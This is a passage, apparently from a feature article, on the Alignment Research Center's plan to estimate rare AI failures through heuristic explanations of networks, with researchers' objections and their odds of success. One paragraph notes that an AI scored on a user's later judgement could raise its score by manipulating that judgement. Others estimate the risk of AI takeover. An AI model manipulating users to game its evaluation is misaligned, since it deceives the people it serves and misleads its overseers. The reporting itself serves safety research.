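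Even with a perfect detector, developers would have no formula for the distribution of real inputs. If they treated a generator of realistic inputs as part of the model, the failure probability would become a purely mathematical quantity. But the generator has to learn from real data, so ARC would then have to explain the generator too. Hilton at first hoped to postpone this problem. After discussing it with others, he agreed that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid the problem of brute facts.

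Winer describes a simple case in which sampling the inputs and calculating the outputs work well together. Each input is one number from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We use T inputs to estimate the mean and then calculate the model's average output for that Gaussian. The expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does if we run the model on all T inputs and average the outputs, but it is smaller by a constant factor.

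The gain can be large for rare events. If the inputs are Gaussian with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model fails on inputs above 5, the failure probability is about 2.9 in ten million. A hundred inputs typically give the mean to within 0.1, which puts the estimate between 1.7 and 4.8 in ten million, even though probably none of them causes a failure. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If one input in 10,000 came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, a hundred inputs would almost certainly not reveal this, and the estimate would be about 100 times too low.

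Agents make the problem harder because their success depends on things outside the model. Matolcsi points out that an explanation of why an agent solves programming problems must include the fact that its Python interpreter works. If the agent searches the web or hires people, the explanation must cover them as well. Christiano accepts this and wants the estimator to learn such facts by prediction, as a model does.

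He also agrees with Matolcsi that an AI that builds another AI may be unable to tell whether the new one is safe. ARC's methods are meant to help it check, but they would not guarantee that all later systems are safe.

Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data. He thinks the problem recently changed from one ARC didn't know how to approach into a series of limited technical questions.

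### The missing ingredients and the odds

Winer considers estimators the most advanced part of the plan, although the successful ones are for random networks. ARC does not yet have a general way to turn a trained network's structure into advice. Winer thinks the most neglected part is defining good behaviour. Training requires a mathematically precise function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, even if that function is slow to compute.

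Winer favours an AI that follows the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. Such an AI could raise its score by manipulating that judgement instead of improving the world, and preventing this is a separate technical problem. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to behave the way he favours, but ARC has not worked out how and won't be able to test its ideas for years.

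Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about 0%. He admits this may sound overconfident. But he says that if he raised the figure out of caution, he would have to go back to ARC because the stakes are so high, so he relies on his own judgement of the arguments. He also thinks there is a decent chance that the research will produce a useful technique along the way.

His impression was that ARC's researchers usually gave the full plan a 10% to 20% chance. Christiano's own figure of about 10% is the chance that ARC will find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real data, and use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

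Hilton's case for the research depends less on the detector plan. He thinks a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if ARC could apply it convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting but thought such a framework would also face the problem of brute facts.

Christiano argues for ARC's work as a backup. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

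Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In September, Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI. He still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but planned to make ARC's research his main focus for six months. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
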